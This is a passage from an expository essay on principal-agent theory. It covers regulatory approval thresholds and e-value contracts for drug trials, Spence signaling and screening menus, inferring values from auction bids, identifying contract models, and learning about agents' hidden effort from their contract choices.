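| Two trials | 0.0625% | $100 billion | $13 million | None |
| One strong trial | 0.5% | $1 billion | −$45 million | 10% |
| One strong trial | 0.5% | $10 billion | $0 | None |
| One strong trial | 0.5% | $100 billion | $450 million | None |
| Either of two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion | −$1 million | 99% |
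| Either of two trials | 4.94% | $10 billion | $444 million | None |
| Either of two trials | 4.94% | $100 billion | $4.9 billion | None |

Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial rule is stricter than necessary for typical drugs and too lax for the most profitable ones. They would accept a bound of 25 percent, because rejecting a drug that works usually does more harm than approving one that doesn't. That means setting τ at C/(4R). The threshold would be 1.25 percent for a drug worth $1 billion, which is twenty times looser than the two-trial rule, and 0.0125 percent for a drug worth $100 billion, which is five times stricter.

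The FDA has been moving toward fewer trials for every kind of drug. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017, new drugs have most often been approved on the basis of one study. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). That default may not last. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the agency's acting head has retreated from policies announced in journal articles, as this one was.

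If a single trial at the ordinary significance level were enough for approval, a placebo would pass with probability 0.025, and a company could expect to profit from testing one if approval were worth more than $2 billion. The confirmatory evidence would have to be strong enough to make such a test unprofitable.

### What the company really has at stake

Any error in R/C leads directly to an error in the bound. Published estimates of trial costs range from $20 million to $291 million, depending on the sample and whether they report the median or the mean. Bates and colleagues chose a fairly low figure because someone trying to get a placebo approved would run a small, cheap trial. If trials cost $255 million, another of the estimates, the bound for a $10 billion drug under the one-trial rule would be about 20 percent, whereas at $50 million there is no bound.

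The reward is probably harder to estimate. A company knows its sales forecasts better than the regulator does, and it would have a reason to understate them if the threshold depended on them. But an approved drug that doesn't work may earn less than R, because insurers are reluctant to pay for it and patients sue. Bates and colleagues point out that the true share of mistakes would then tend to be lower than the bound.

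The model also assumes that the company gains nothing from the trial except a chance of approval. Suppose the trial also brings a benefit G whatever the result, such as publicity or useful data. The company then enters if R × P(approval) + G ≥ C, and the bound becomes τR/(C − G). In the example with a 25 percent bound, a side benefit worth half the cost of the trial raises the bound to 50 percent, and one worth three quarters of the cost raises it to 100 percent, which is no limit at all.

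Subsidies also make the decision to pay for a test less informative. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, notes that the US Orphan Drug Act tried to lower trial costs and raise rewards for drugs that treat rare conditions. That may well be good policy, but it makes a company's decision to run such a trial weaker evidence that the drug works.

The principal also learns little from the decision to run a trial if someone else pays for it. The bound still holds for an agent that dislikes risk, since it requires a chance of approval higher than C/R. But if a startup's managers share in the gains and bear none of the losses, they may run a trial for almost any product.

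### Thresholds as deterrents

The idea that a test's threshold should depend on money is older than the bound. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) began by asking why regulators use significance tests at all. A regulator that picked whichever option looked better in the data would approve anything that beat the status quo even slightly, which amounts to a test at the 50 percent level. This approach justifies the usual 5 percent level only if a wrongful approval counts 102 times as much as a wrongful rejection of the same size. A regulator that prepared for the worst possible product would never approve anything.

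Tetenov's solution was to treat products as proposals from people who know something about them and pay to have them tested, rather than as random draws. Someone who knows that a product is useless will run a trial only if the chance of approval is at least c/b, where c is the trial's cost and b is the benefit from approval. A test that passes useless products less often than this deters everyone who knows their product is useless. The regulator then loses nothing even in the worst case, and it can still approve good products.

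Bates and colleagues give an example of what happens when the approval threshold doesn't depend on what a trial costs or what approval is worth. A trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a drug known to be ineffective loses $5 million on average, so nobody does it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same test earns $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs will be ineffective.

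Tetenov takes the worst case seriously because the supply of bad ideas may be almost unlimited. Anyone can think up many useless school reforms, for example. A regulator that knew something about the mix of products would set a somewhat looser threshold, letting in a few slightly harmful products to approve more good ones. As the assumed share of bad products approaches 100 percent, the regulator's best threshold approaches the fully deterrent one.

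In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) estimates the deterrent level at around 15 percent for an average late-stage drug trial by dividing the average trial cost of $119.2 million by the average profit of $802 million. For the top tenth of drugs, whose sales are 5.5 times the average, the level falls to 2.7 percent. These levels are enough to keep out a company that knows its drug is useless, but they don't limit τR/C to anything below 100 percent.

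A regulator does not see the agents its rule deters, so it cannot tell how many would participate if it relaxed the rule. In the simulation with promising and unpromising agents, raising τ from 0.005 to 0.009 would barely change the share of mistakes, so a regulator learning from experience might conclude that 0.01 was safe too.

### Paying according to the evidence

A regulator could approve a product by degrees, letting the company sell it more widely if the evidence is stronger. Bates and colleagues model this as a license that caps the company's profit at an amount that depends on the trial's data. To deter a company that knows its product is ineffective, the cap must average no more than C, the cost of the trial, when the product doesn't work. The cap divided by C is then an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 for an ineffective product. A large e-value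 is evidence that the product works, since an ineffective product produces an e-value of 20 or more at most 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective product has a 90 percent chance of a weak result, a 9 percent chance of a good result and a 1 percent chance of an excellent result. A contract pays nothing, $50 million and $500 million for these results. Dividing each payment by the trial's cost gives e-values of 0, 5 and 50. For an ineffective product, the e-value averages 0.95, so the agent receives $9.5 million on average and loses $500,000.

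Ordinary approval fits the same scheme. The e-value is R/C if the product passes and 0 if it fails, so its average for an ineffective product is at most τR/C. The same τR/C that bounds the share of mistakes therefore also limits what a company gets back, on average, for each dollar it spends testing an ineffective product: at most 25 cents if τR/C = 0.25.

It follows from the definitions that a contract deters agents with ineffective products exactly when its payments, divided by C, are an e-value. Bates and colleagues prove that only such contracts maximize the regulator's worst-case outcome. If testing an ineffective product were profitable, a regulator facing almost only ineffective products would do worse than by approving nothing.

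Suppose the regulator lets the company pick any contract of this kind. If the company can earn at most R and wants the highest average profit, it will choose an all-or-nothing test that passes ineffective products with probability C/R, which is Tetenov's threshold. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (2026) extends the approach to several agents competing for the same resources.

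### When the company chooses the size of the trial

Companies decide whether to run a trial and also how large to make it. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that knows how effective its product is and pays a fixed cost plus a cost for each participant. The regulator wants to avoid approving products worse than existing ones, but it also counts it as an error when a company with a good product doesn't seek approval.

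At the critical threshold, a product exactly as good as the existing treatment would break even. Below it, only better products enter, so loosening the threshold up to that point lets in more good products and no bad ones. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, whatever the mix of products and however the regulator weighs the two errors. A threshold above the critical one lets in some bad products.

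The trials a regulator sees can mislead it about whether its approval threshold is too strict. When it loosens a strict threshold, products that are only slightly better than existing ones start to enter trials, and many of them fail. The failure rate among good products on trial can then rise even though more good products are approved. A regulator that looked only at those failures might tighten the threshold again.

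Hossain and colleagues estimate a critical threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 for a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion. With the $50 million trial cost used in the table, C/R for the same drug would be 0.01. Their estimate is higher mainly because their fixed costs, which have a median of around $650 million for cancer drugs, include research and development. But money spent before the trial cannot be a reason for a company not to run it. Those costs do count if the model is about the earlier decision to develop a drug, but at that point the company would hardly know how well the drug works.

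### Menus that reveal the belief

A yes-or-no decision about a single test gives the regulator only a lower limit on the company's confidence. The regulator can learn more by offering a choice of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies menus in which each contract has its own threshold, cost and reward.

Suppose one kind of company believes its product has an 80 percent chance of working, and another believes its product has a 20 percent chance. Approval is worth 100 to both. The lenient test has a threshold of 0.05 and passes 80 percent of working products, while the strict test has a threshold of 0.01 and passes 56 percent.

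| Contract | Cost | Confident company: chance of approval | Confident company: expected profit | Doubtful company: chance of approval | Doubtful company: expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 25 | 65% | 40 | 20% | −5 |
| Strict test | 10 | 45% | 35 | 12% | 2 |

The confident company takes the lenient test and the doubtful one takes the strict test, so their choices reveal what they believe. The regulator also wants them to choose this way, because it can accept a looser threshold for products that are more likely to work.

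With many types of company, each company chooses a contract by the same highest-line rule used to choose an action in the three-action example, with the company's doubt in place of the share α. Shi and colleagues prove that the regulator can always build a menu that separates the types and gives each one the test the regulator would have chosen had it known the company's belief. They also show that the extra money this takes can be as small as the regulator likes. In the example, the confident company could earn 35 from the strict test, so the regulator could raise the cost of the lenient test from 25 to just under 30 and still attract the company.

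To build such a menu in general, the regulator has to control costs and rewards as well as thresholds, and know how often each test detects a working product. Regulators don't usually decide what an approved drug earns, and if rewards are fixed, some tests can separate only certain ranges of belief.

### Agents who can stop early

Many trials produce results gradually, so a company that can stop at any time could wait for a lucky streak. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) ask which contracts still deter companies with ineffective products. If the company collects a single payment when it stops, the possible payments divided by C must form an e-process, a running score that averages at most 1 for an ineffective product no matter how the company decides when to stop.

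The regulator can also pay in stages, each time the score first reaches a milestone. An ineffective product ever reaches a score of a with probability at most 1/a, so a payment r at that milestone costs at most r/a on average. Suppose entry costs $10 million and the contract pays $2 million at a score of 2, another $4 million at 4 and another $64 million at 8. The average payout to an ineffective product is at most 1 + 1 + 8 = $10 million, which is no more than the entry cost.

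Under staged payments, the company never has a reason to stop, because it keeps what it has earned and continuing costs nothing. With a single payment, the score can fall again, so the company has to decide when to stop and collect, and a patient company waits for a larger payment. But real trials cost money to continue. The earlier e-value contracts of Bates and colleagues allow for such costs, but only when the maximum number of rounds is fixed in advance.

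### Reporting the size of the effect

A regulator might also want the company to say beforehand how well its product works. A payment rule that deters useless products does not necessarily make this report honest. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows the problem with basing the payment on a standard e-value, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under the reported effect and under no effect. If the true effect is 1 and the data have a standard deviation of 1, a company that reports 1 earns 2.7 times the entry cost on average. A company that reports 3 earns an average of 20 times the cost, because the rule then pays enormous sums for rare, very high results.

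Ramdas's alternative pays more the closer the result falls to the reported effect, and less the closer it falls to zero. For a report m and a result x, the payment is C multiplied by

1 + η[K(x − m) − K(x)],

where K is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero and η is a number between 0 and 1. If the data follow a normal distribution, the honest report earns the most on average however noisy they are, so neither side needs to know the noise level. With the same true effect and noise as before, η = 0.5 and K(x) = exp(−x²/2), an honest company makes an average profit of about 8 percent of the entry cost, while one that reports 3 loses about 15 percent. If the product is useless, every report loses money on average.

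These payments stay close to the entry cost, so strong evidence earns little extra. Ramdas fixes this by adding a second payment that grows with the evidence and does not depend on the report. The method requires a company that cares only about its average profit, reports before the trial and cannot tamper with the data. If the company can also choose when to stop the trial, an honest report may no longer be the most profitable, and Ramdas does not resolve that case.

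## Reading a hidden type from signals, menus and bids

The menu of drug tests separated the two companies because paying extra for the lenient test raised the confident company's chance of approval much more than the doubtful company's.

An agent's action can reveal its type if the next step up costs a higher type less than a lower type, or benefits the higher type more. Economists call this condition single crossing. If we plot pay against action and draw a curve for each type through the combinations it finds equally good, the curves of two types cross at most once.

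A difference in total cost is not enough, since only the differences between the costs of the options affect which one an agent picks from a list. Suppose that one supplier spends 1 on each unit and another spends 2. From the same list, the first picks q₁ units for a payment of t₁, and the second picks q₂ units for t₂. Each likes its own choice at least as well as the other's, so

t₁ − q₁ ≥ t₂ − q₂ and t₂ − 2q₂ ≥ t₁ − 2q₁.

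Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves q₁ ≥ q₂, so the low-cost supplier never produces less than the high-cost one, whatever the list pays. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, compare these inequalities to the revealed preference arguments of consumer theory. But the two suppliers may choose the same quantity, and then the principal cannot tell which is which.

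### Spence's schooling example

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described an employer that cannot tell how productive applicants are until it hires them. Some are worth 1 to the employer and the rest 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but reaching level y costs the more productive workers y/2 in money and effort, while it costs the others y.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with schooling of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. Any amount of schooling other than 0 or y* is a waste. The less productive workers skip school if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. The more productive workers go if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker would keep 0.5 with schooling and 1 without it, while a more productive worker keeps 1.25 with schooling. The employer later sees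 how its recruits perform and finds that it judged all of them correctly.

A requirement of 1.9 separates the groups no better than one of 1.1, and it costs the productive workers more. Being recognized may even leave them worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody goes to school, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With any requirement above 1, productive workers keep less than that after paying for school.

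Separation also requires a level of schooling that is worthwhile for only one type. If schooling comes only in amounts of 1 and 3, the smaller amount is worthwhile for everyone and the larger for no one.

Separation may not happen even when it is possible. With the same equal groups and requirement of 1.5, suppose the employer believes that people without schooling are an even mix and pays them 1.5. A productive worker would keep only 1.25 by going to school, so nobody goes. The people without schooling are then an even mix, as the employer believed, so it has no reason to change its mind. In this outcome, called pooling, the workers' choices reveal nothing about their productivity.

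Workers can also pool by all going to school. If the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to anyone without, a less productive worker who goes keeps 1.1 after the cost of schooling, and a more productive one keeps 1.3. Both types therefore go, and the employer can't use schooling to tell them apart. Spence points out that such a requirement could survive even if schooling cost everyone the same.

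The workers' costs and productivities are the same in all these cases, so an observer can't interpret schooling without knowing the wages workers were responding to. In another of Spence's examples, men and women are equally productive, but the employer requires 1.1 units of schooling from men and 1.9 from women. The productive members of both groups are worth 2, but someone who saw only their schooling might think the women were more able.

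### What disclosure costs the principal

Spence's workers bear the cost of revealing their type, but a principal that writes the contracts usually has to pay for the disclosure itself. Laffont and Martimort analyze a principal that buys goods from an agent whose cost per unit is private. Suppose the cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and q units are worth 5q − q²/2 to the principal. If the principal knew the type, it would buy 4 units from a low-cost agent for a total of 4, or 3 units from a high-cost agent for a total of 6. Either payment would just cover the agent's cost.

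If the principal offers those two contracts as a menu, a low-cost agent takes the one meant for a high-cost agent. It makes 3 units at a cost of 3, is paid 6 and keeps 3. Both types choose 3 units, so the principal can't tell them apart. To separate them, the principal has to let the low-cost agent make at least as much profit from its own contract as it would from the high-cost agent's.

| What the principal offers | Low-cost agent's choice | High-cost agent's choice | Principal's average gain |
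|---|---|---|---|
| The contract for the agent's type, if it knows the type | 4 units for 4 | 3 units for 6 | 6.25 |
| Menu: 4 units for 4, or 3 units for 6 | 3 units for 6 | 3 units for 6 | 4.5 |
| Menu: 4 units for 7, or 3 units for 6 | 4 units for 7 | 3 units for 6 | 4.75 |
| Menu: 4 units for 6, or 2 units for 4 | 4 units for 6 | 2 units for 4 | 5 |
| One contract: 4 units for 4 | 4 units for 4 | Stays out | 4 |

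The principal's best menu is 4 units for 6 or 2 units for 4. It leaves the low-cost agent a profit of 2, which economists call its information rent. This rent matches what the agent would earn by taking the high-cost agent's contract, which is the difference in unit costs multiplied by the quantity in that contract. The principal buys only 2 units from the high-cost agent, although 3 would create more value, because a smaller quantity reduces the rent. The principal earns 1.25 less on average than it would if it knew the agent's type, losing 1 to rent and 0.25 to reduced trade.

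Laffont and Martimort give the rule for the best cut. If S′(q) is the value of one more unit to the principal, θ_L and θ_H are the low and high unit costs, and ν is the share of low-cost agents, the high-cost agent's quantity should satisfy

S′(q) = θ_H + (ν / (1 − ν)) × (θ_H − θ_L).

In the example this gives 5 − q = 2 + 1, so q = 2. As low-cost agents become more common, the principal pays the rent more often and further reduces the quantity in the contract for high-cost agents. Once three quarters of agents are low-cost, the principal does best to offer only the 4-unit contract. The principal still learns each agent's type, because high-cost agents decline that contract.

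A more elaborate procedure, with interviews or several rounds of offers, could not get the information more cheaply. For any such procedure, the principal can work out what each type would end up producing and earning, then ask the agent for its type and give it that type's result. The agent gains nothing by lying, because it would get a result it could have had in the original procedure by acting like the other type, and it chose not to. This argument is called the revelation principle, and it means that a principal facing two types never needs a menu of more than two contracts. Laffont and Martimort trace it to Allan Gibbard's 1973 work on voting, which economists later extended.

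The revelation principle assumes that the principal sticks to the menu it announced. An agent may prefer to hide its type if it expects the principal to use that information against it later.

### Working back from a bid to a value

A company bidding for a contract or a painting has a finer menu than these suppliers because it can bid any amount. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so everyone bids less than the object is worth to them. The gap depends on the competition, which a researcher can see in the record of bids.

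Take a bidder with value v that bids b against n − 1 rivals. Write G(b) for the share of bids below b and g(b) for the density of bids at b, meaning how thickly bids cluster there. If the rivals' bids are independent of each other, the bidder wins with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ and gains v − b when it does. Raising the bid slightly wins a few more auctions but costs more in every auction the bidder would have won anyway. At the best bid, the two effects balance, which gives

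v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b)).

Every term on the right-hand side can come from bid data. The online chapter *Structural Models of Auctions* explains that the correction is large where bids are sparse and shrinks as the number of bidders grows. A slightly lower bid rarely loses the auction where bids are sparse, so bidders there have more reason to bid below their true value.

Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each does best to bid half its value, so bids are spread evenly between 0 and ½. Then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so the correction is 2b/2 = b and the value is 2b. A bid of 0.3 therefore implies a value of 0.6. With five bidders, each bids four fifths of its value and the correction falls to b/4, so a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.375.

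Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) proved in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* that bids and the number of bidders are enough to identify the distribution of values, without assuming a particular formula for it. Their method first estimates the distribution of bids, G, and its density, g, and uses them to calculate the value behind each observed bid. It then estimates the distribution of values from those calculated values, so the researcher never has to solve for the bidding strategy.

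The calculation assumes that bidders care only about their average gain and choose the best bid against the actual distribution of rival bids. A bidder that dislikes risk bids closer to its value to avoid losing, so the formula would overstate its value. Guerre and colleagues also assume that bidders' values are private and independent. The data allow a partial check of these assumptions. Bidders with higher values lose more by losing the auction, so they should never bid less than bidders with lower values. If the calculated value falls as the bid rises, some assumption must be wrong.

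### Contracts with a hidden type and hidden effort

A firm's type is harder to infer from its contract when its effort is hidden too. If a regulated utility reports low costs, it may have an efficient plant or managers who worked hard. Perrigne and Vuong (2011) showed in *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* that a researcher can still separate the two in a standard model of regulation, developed by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. In principle, the data identify how unpleasant effort is to the firm and how types are distributed, as well as the demand and cost functions. To identify what public money costs society, the researcher also needs an instrument, an outside source of variation.

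These results depend on an assumption about the principal. Aryal, Perrigne and Vuong (2016) explain in *Identification of Insurance Models with Multidimensional Screening* that research on contracts has usually had to assume that both the principal's offer and the agent's response to it were optimal.

The two-type menu shows how much this assumption adds. Suppose an outsider sees the menu of 4 units for 6 or 2 units for 4, and knows that each contract is chosen by one of two types. The outsider can infer that the agents who make 4 units have a unit cost of at most 1 and that the others have a unit cost between 1 and 2. If the outsider also assumes that the principal designed the most profitable menu, they can work out both costs exactly. An optimal menu leaves the low-cost agent indifferent between the contracts, so its cost is 1, and leaves the high-cost agent no profit, so its cost is 2.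 But agents with costs of 0.5 and 1.5 would make the same choices, so if those were the true costs and the principal had designed the menu carelessly, the outsider would get both costs wrong.

This assumption suits an economist studying someone else's contracts, but it is little use to a principal trying to learn its agents' possible costs, because the principal must already know those possible costs to design the optimal menu.

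Even if we assume the principal acts optimally, the data don't always determine every part of the model. Gayle and Miller (2012) studied executive pay using data on companies' profits and managers' compensation. They found that the conditions for profit maximization narrow managers' risk aversion only to a range, though the rest of the model can be determined exactly once risk aversion is known.

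A change in the contract can replace the assumption. D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, studied interviewers at Insee, the French statistics office, who earn a small fee for each household on their list and a bonus for each completed interview. In 2003, the bonus rose from 20.2 to 22.9 euros, for reasons apparently unrelated to the interviewers' costs. The average response rate among families rose from about 80 percent to 83 percent. An interviewer works until raising the response rate slightly would take more effort than the extra bonus is worth, so the two bonuses give information about the cost of effort at two levels.

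Using one change in the bonus, D’Haultfœuille and Février could derive only bounds on the cost of effort and the distribution of types. Guided by these bounds, they assumed particular shapes for both and estimated that hidden information reduced what Insee could achieve by about 22 percent. They also estimated that Insee's simple bonus fell up to 16 percent short of the best possible contract, so it would have been a mistake to assume that Insee had chosen optimally.

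### When different types make the same choice

Single crossing works best when types differ in only one respect and so can be put in order, but insurance customers differ in at least two. A driver who expects 0.3 accidents a year and barely minds risk may pay as much for cover as one who expects 0.1 but is much more averse to risk. If both choose the same policy, which economists call bunching, the insurer can't tell them apart by that choice. Aryal and colleagues note that an insurer can't avoid bunching when customers have two hidden dimensions, however many policies it offers.

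They solve this by looking at the claims drivers make after choosing a policy. If everyone with a given policy expected 0.2 accidents a year, the number of accidents per driver would vary by chance alone, with a variance of 0.2 under the usual Poisson model. If half expected 0.1 and half expected 0.3, the average would still be 0.2 but the variance would be 0.21. With enough drivers, the pattern of claims shows how risk is distributed among people who chose the same policy. Together with the choice of policy, it can also show how their dislike of risk is distributed.

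This works for the population but does not reveal any one driver's type. It also assumes that careful driving does not affect the damage, which rules out one kind of hidden effort. When the insurer offers only a few policies, the researcher needs other customer characteristics that vary widely, but the insurer's menu no longer has to be optimal. Drivers may not report damage below the deductible, the part of each loss they pay themselves. The chance of such small losses then remains unknown.

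A principal sometimes does better by not separating types. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2013) studies agents who know privately how likely each level of effort is to succeed. The best contract gives a whole range of agents with poor chances the same fixed payment, which leaves them no profit. If agents don't mind risk, it also gives those in an intermediate range shared contracts with variable pay. These agents' choices reveal only which range they belong to, because learning more would reduce the principal's profit.

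Pooling can also occur with just two types if the principal wants more from the high-cost agent. Suppose the high-cost supplier makes better goods, so that q of its units are worth 8q − q²/2 instead of 5q − q²/2. If the principal knew the type, it would buy 6 units from the high-cost supplier and 4 from the low-cost one. But by the inequalities at the start of this section, no menu can make the high-cost supplier produce more than the low-cost one. The principal's best offer is a single contract for 4.5 units at a total price of 9, which both types accept.

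### Bidders who are still learning

All of these methods assume that agents have already found their best choice. That is doubtful in search engines' ad auctions, where competitors come and go and many advertisers use software that keeps adjusting their bids. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) make the weaker assumption that an advertiser has low regret. Regret here means how much more the advertiser itself would have earned with the best single bid, chosen in hindsight, than with the bids it made.

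Suppose an advertiser kept changing its bid and averaged 10 clicks a day for a total of $10. If a click is worth v dollars to the advertiser, its profit was 10v − 10 dollars a day. A fixed low bid would have brought 6 clicks a day for $5, for a profit of 6v − 5. If the advertiser's regret is at most r dollars a day, then 10v − 10 ≥ 6v − 5 − r. Each alternative fixed bid gives an inequality of this kind.

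| Fixed bid | Clicks a day | Payment a day | What follows for the value of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | $5 | v ≥ 1.25 − r/4 |
| Middle | 12 | $11 | v ≤ 0.50 + r/2 |
| High | 14 | $18 | v ≤ 2.00 + r/4 |

No value of v satisfies all three inequalities if r = 0, so the advertiser can't have been bidding perfectly. The smallest regret that fits is $1 a day, and it requires a click to be worth $1. If the researcher allows regret of up to $2 a day, a click could be worth anything from $0.75 to $1.50. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret that satisfy the inequalities the rationalizable set. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), which applies the method to bidders who often changed their bids, notes that the method can't identify a single value, whereas equilibrium methods can.

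*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls choosing the value with the smallest regret a reasonable way to get a single estimate, which is $1 in the example. But the advertiser's actual regret may be larger than this minimum, and more data of the same kind can't show how large it is. The better an agent has learned to bid, the narrower the range of values consistent with its bids.

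The researcher also needs to know what each alternative bid would have brought. An auction platform can calculate this from its rules and everyone's bids. Hartline notes that a researcher without those records needs bidders that experimented enough for the researcher to work it out from their own results.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. Under weak assumptions about how smoothly clicks and prices respond to bids, Nekipelov and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated set shrinks almost as fast as the error in an equilibrium estimate. Halving the error in the set takes a little more than eight times as many auctions. In data from Microsoft's search advertising, they found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 percent below their estimated value. Each advertiser's bids were close to the best possible for some of its listings, but for most, its bidding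 errors were well above zero. This suggests that the advertiser was still learning and that assuming equilibrium would have led to a misreading of its bids.

Later work supports the weaker assumption. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) reduced the set to a single estimate by treating values with lower regret as more likely, and that their method predicted people's behavior in experiments better than classical models did. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) applied a related method to real ad auctions and predicted better than classical methods how bidders would respond to changes such as a different supply of advertising space.

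## When effort is unseen and only results are observed

An employer who can't see how hard an employee works can still see which pay schemes the employee prefers. Suppose an employee turns down a fixed wage for a contract that pays only if a project succeeds. They must think they can make success fairly likely without more effort than they are willing to make. They may be good at the job or they may not mind hard work, and the employer can't tell which from this choice.

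### What choices between contracts reveal

Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, works out what a principal could learn from a complete record of an agent's choices between pairs of contracts. After accepting a contract, the agent chooses its effort, which the principal never sees. Sinander proves that the record determines the agent's attitude to risk and the lowest cost at which the agent can produce each distribution of results. (The proof requires payments that can push the agent's utility up or down without limit.)

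The attitude to risk comes from choices between gambles that have nothing to do with the agent's work. The costs come from finding, for each contract, the fixed payment that the agent considers equally good. Suppose a project either succeeds or fails, and an agent that doesn't mind risk considers a bonus of b for success exactly as good as a fixed payment of b², for every bonus up to ½. A bonus of 0.3 is then worth 0.09 to it. Under a bonus of b, the agent could have aimed for any success probability p, which would have left it with bp − c(p), where c(p) is the cost. None of these options can be worth more than b², so

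c(p) ≥ bp − b².

Every bonus gives a lower limit of this kind. For a given p, the limit is highest at b = p/2, where it equals p²/4, and Sinander's result implies that the highest limit is the true cost. A success probability of 0.6 therefore costs this agent 0.09.

The principal can't separate the cost of effort from what the effort achieves. Suppose that for Ann, effort e brings a success probability of 2e and costs e², while for Ben it brings a success probability of e and costs e²/4. To succeed with probability p, Ann needs effort p/2 and Ben needs effort p, but either way the cost is p²/4. They therefore respond identically to every contract that pays only for results. Under a bonus of 0.3 for success, for example, both succeed 60 percent of the time and keep 0.09 on average after their costs, though Ben puts in twice the effort.

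A principal that only wants to set pay can ignore the difference, but it matters for rules about effort itself. If effort is working time and a new law caps it at 0.25, Ann's success probability falls to 0.5 and Ben's to 0.25. The principal would need some record of effort to predict this. Sinander notes that such data are rare outside the laboratory, where experimenters can, for example, time people on a task.

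### Confidence and optimism

The costs that Sinander recovers also depend on the agent's beliefs about what its effort will achieve, and those beliefs may be wrong. Ann would make the same choices between contracts if she wrongly believed that effort e brought a success probability of 2e.

Sinander uses choices between contracts to define two kinds of belief that people often confuse. One agent is more confident than another if it chooses a contract with variable pay over a fixed payment whenever the other would. This is true exactly when the two have the same attitude to risk and the more confident agent sees no higher cost for any distribution of results. One agent is more optimistic than another if it is more inclined to choose the steeper of two contracts, meaning the one that pays relatively more for good results. The more optimistic agent sees good results as less costly relative to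 bad ones.

In the following example, the ordinary agent succeeds 40 percent of the time if it does whatever is easiest, and succeeding more or less often takes extra effort.

| Agent | Cost of success probability p | Value of a payment of 0.4 for success | Value of a payment of 0.4 for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (p − 0.4)² | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| More confident | (p − 0.4)²/2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
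| More optimistic | (p − 0.5)² | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The confident agent thinks it can change the result in either direction with little effort, so it values both the contract that pays for success and the one that pays for failure more than the ordinary agent does. The optimistic agent thinks success is likely anyway, so it values the payment for failure less. The payment for success alone can't tell the confident agent from the optimistic one. Sinander shows that if a principal offers only contracts that pay more for better results, a more optimistic agent always looks more confident too. Telling them apart takes a contract that rewards failure, which few principals would want to offer.

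Contract choices also don't show that an agent is overconfident, because a low cost may reflect real ability. Sinander defines overconfidence as more confidence than the facts justify, so the principal also needs the facts, and results can supply some of them. When success pays 0.4, the confident agent in the table chooses its effort expecting to succeed 80 percent of the time. If it succeeds only 60 percent of the time over a long run, its belief was wrong.

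The principal can also check whether the model fits the agent. The optimistic agent values both contracts in the table at 0.24. If a coin toss after the work decides which one applies, the agent expects 0.2 whether it succeeds or fails, so the arrangement is worth only 0.2 to it. An agent that can adapt its effort to its contract never gains from this kind of uncertainty. The model would therefore be wrong about an agent that preferred the coin toss to either contract, or one that worked less hard just because its fixed pay had gone up.

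### Actions that no contract can induce

In the earlier example, the agent never took the fourth action because a mix of actions 2 and 3 gave the same odds at a cost of 1.5 instead of 1.8. Sinander's method would reveal the cost of 1.5 but never the 1.8.

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991 that actions like this one are the only ones a principal can't induce. If no mix of the other actions produces the same odds at a lower average cost, some contract makes the action one of the agent's best choices. Dütting and colleagues prove this with linear programming. They look for the smallest expected payment that would induce the action, a problem with a companion whose solutions give lower limits on that payment. In the example, giving actions 2 and 3 weights of k/2 each in the companion problem shows that the principal would have to pay at least 0.3k on average. Since k can be arbitrarily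 large, no payment is enough.

The principal does not need to know this cost as long as it pays only for results. But suppose the fourth action is a safer way of working that a regulator plans to make compulsory. The principal would want to know its cost, but could not learn it from any record of how the agent responded to bonuses. If the principal could watch the work, it could pay for the action directly and see how much the agent demanded.

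### Learning from one result at a time

Most principals don't have a complete record of choices between contracts. They post a contract, see one random result, pay what they owe and decide what to post next. They may not know what actions are open to the agent, what those actions cost or how likely each result is under each action. The agent may also be a different person each time. A principal that sees actions can see when the agent switches from one to another, but a principal that sees only results has to infer a switch from a change in their frequency.

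Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, studied how fast a principal's regret grows when it observes only results. Rewards and payments in their model lie between 0 and 1. If the principal considers only linear contracts, its regret over S rounds grows like S^(2/3), and no method can improve on that rate. If it can set a separate payment for each of m outcomes, their method keeps regret to about S^(1 − 1/(2m+1)). For large m, this is nearly proportional to S, as regret would be if the principal learned nothing.

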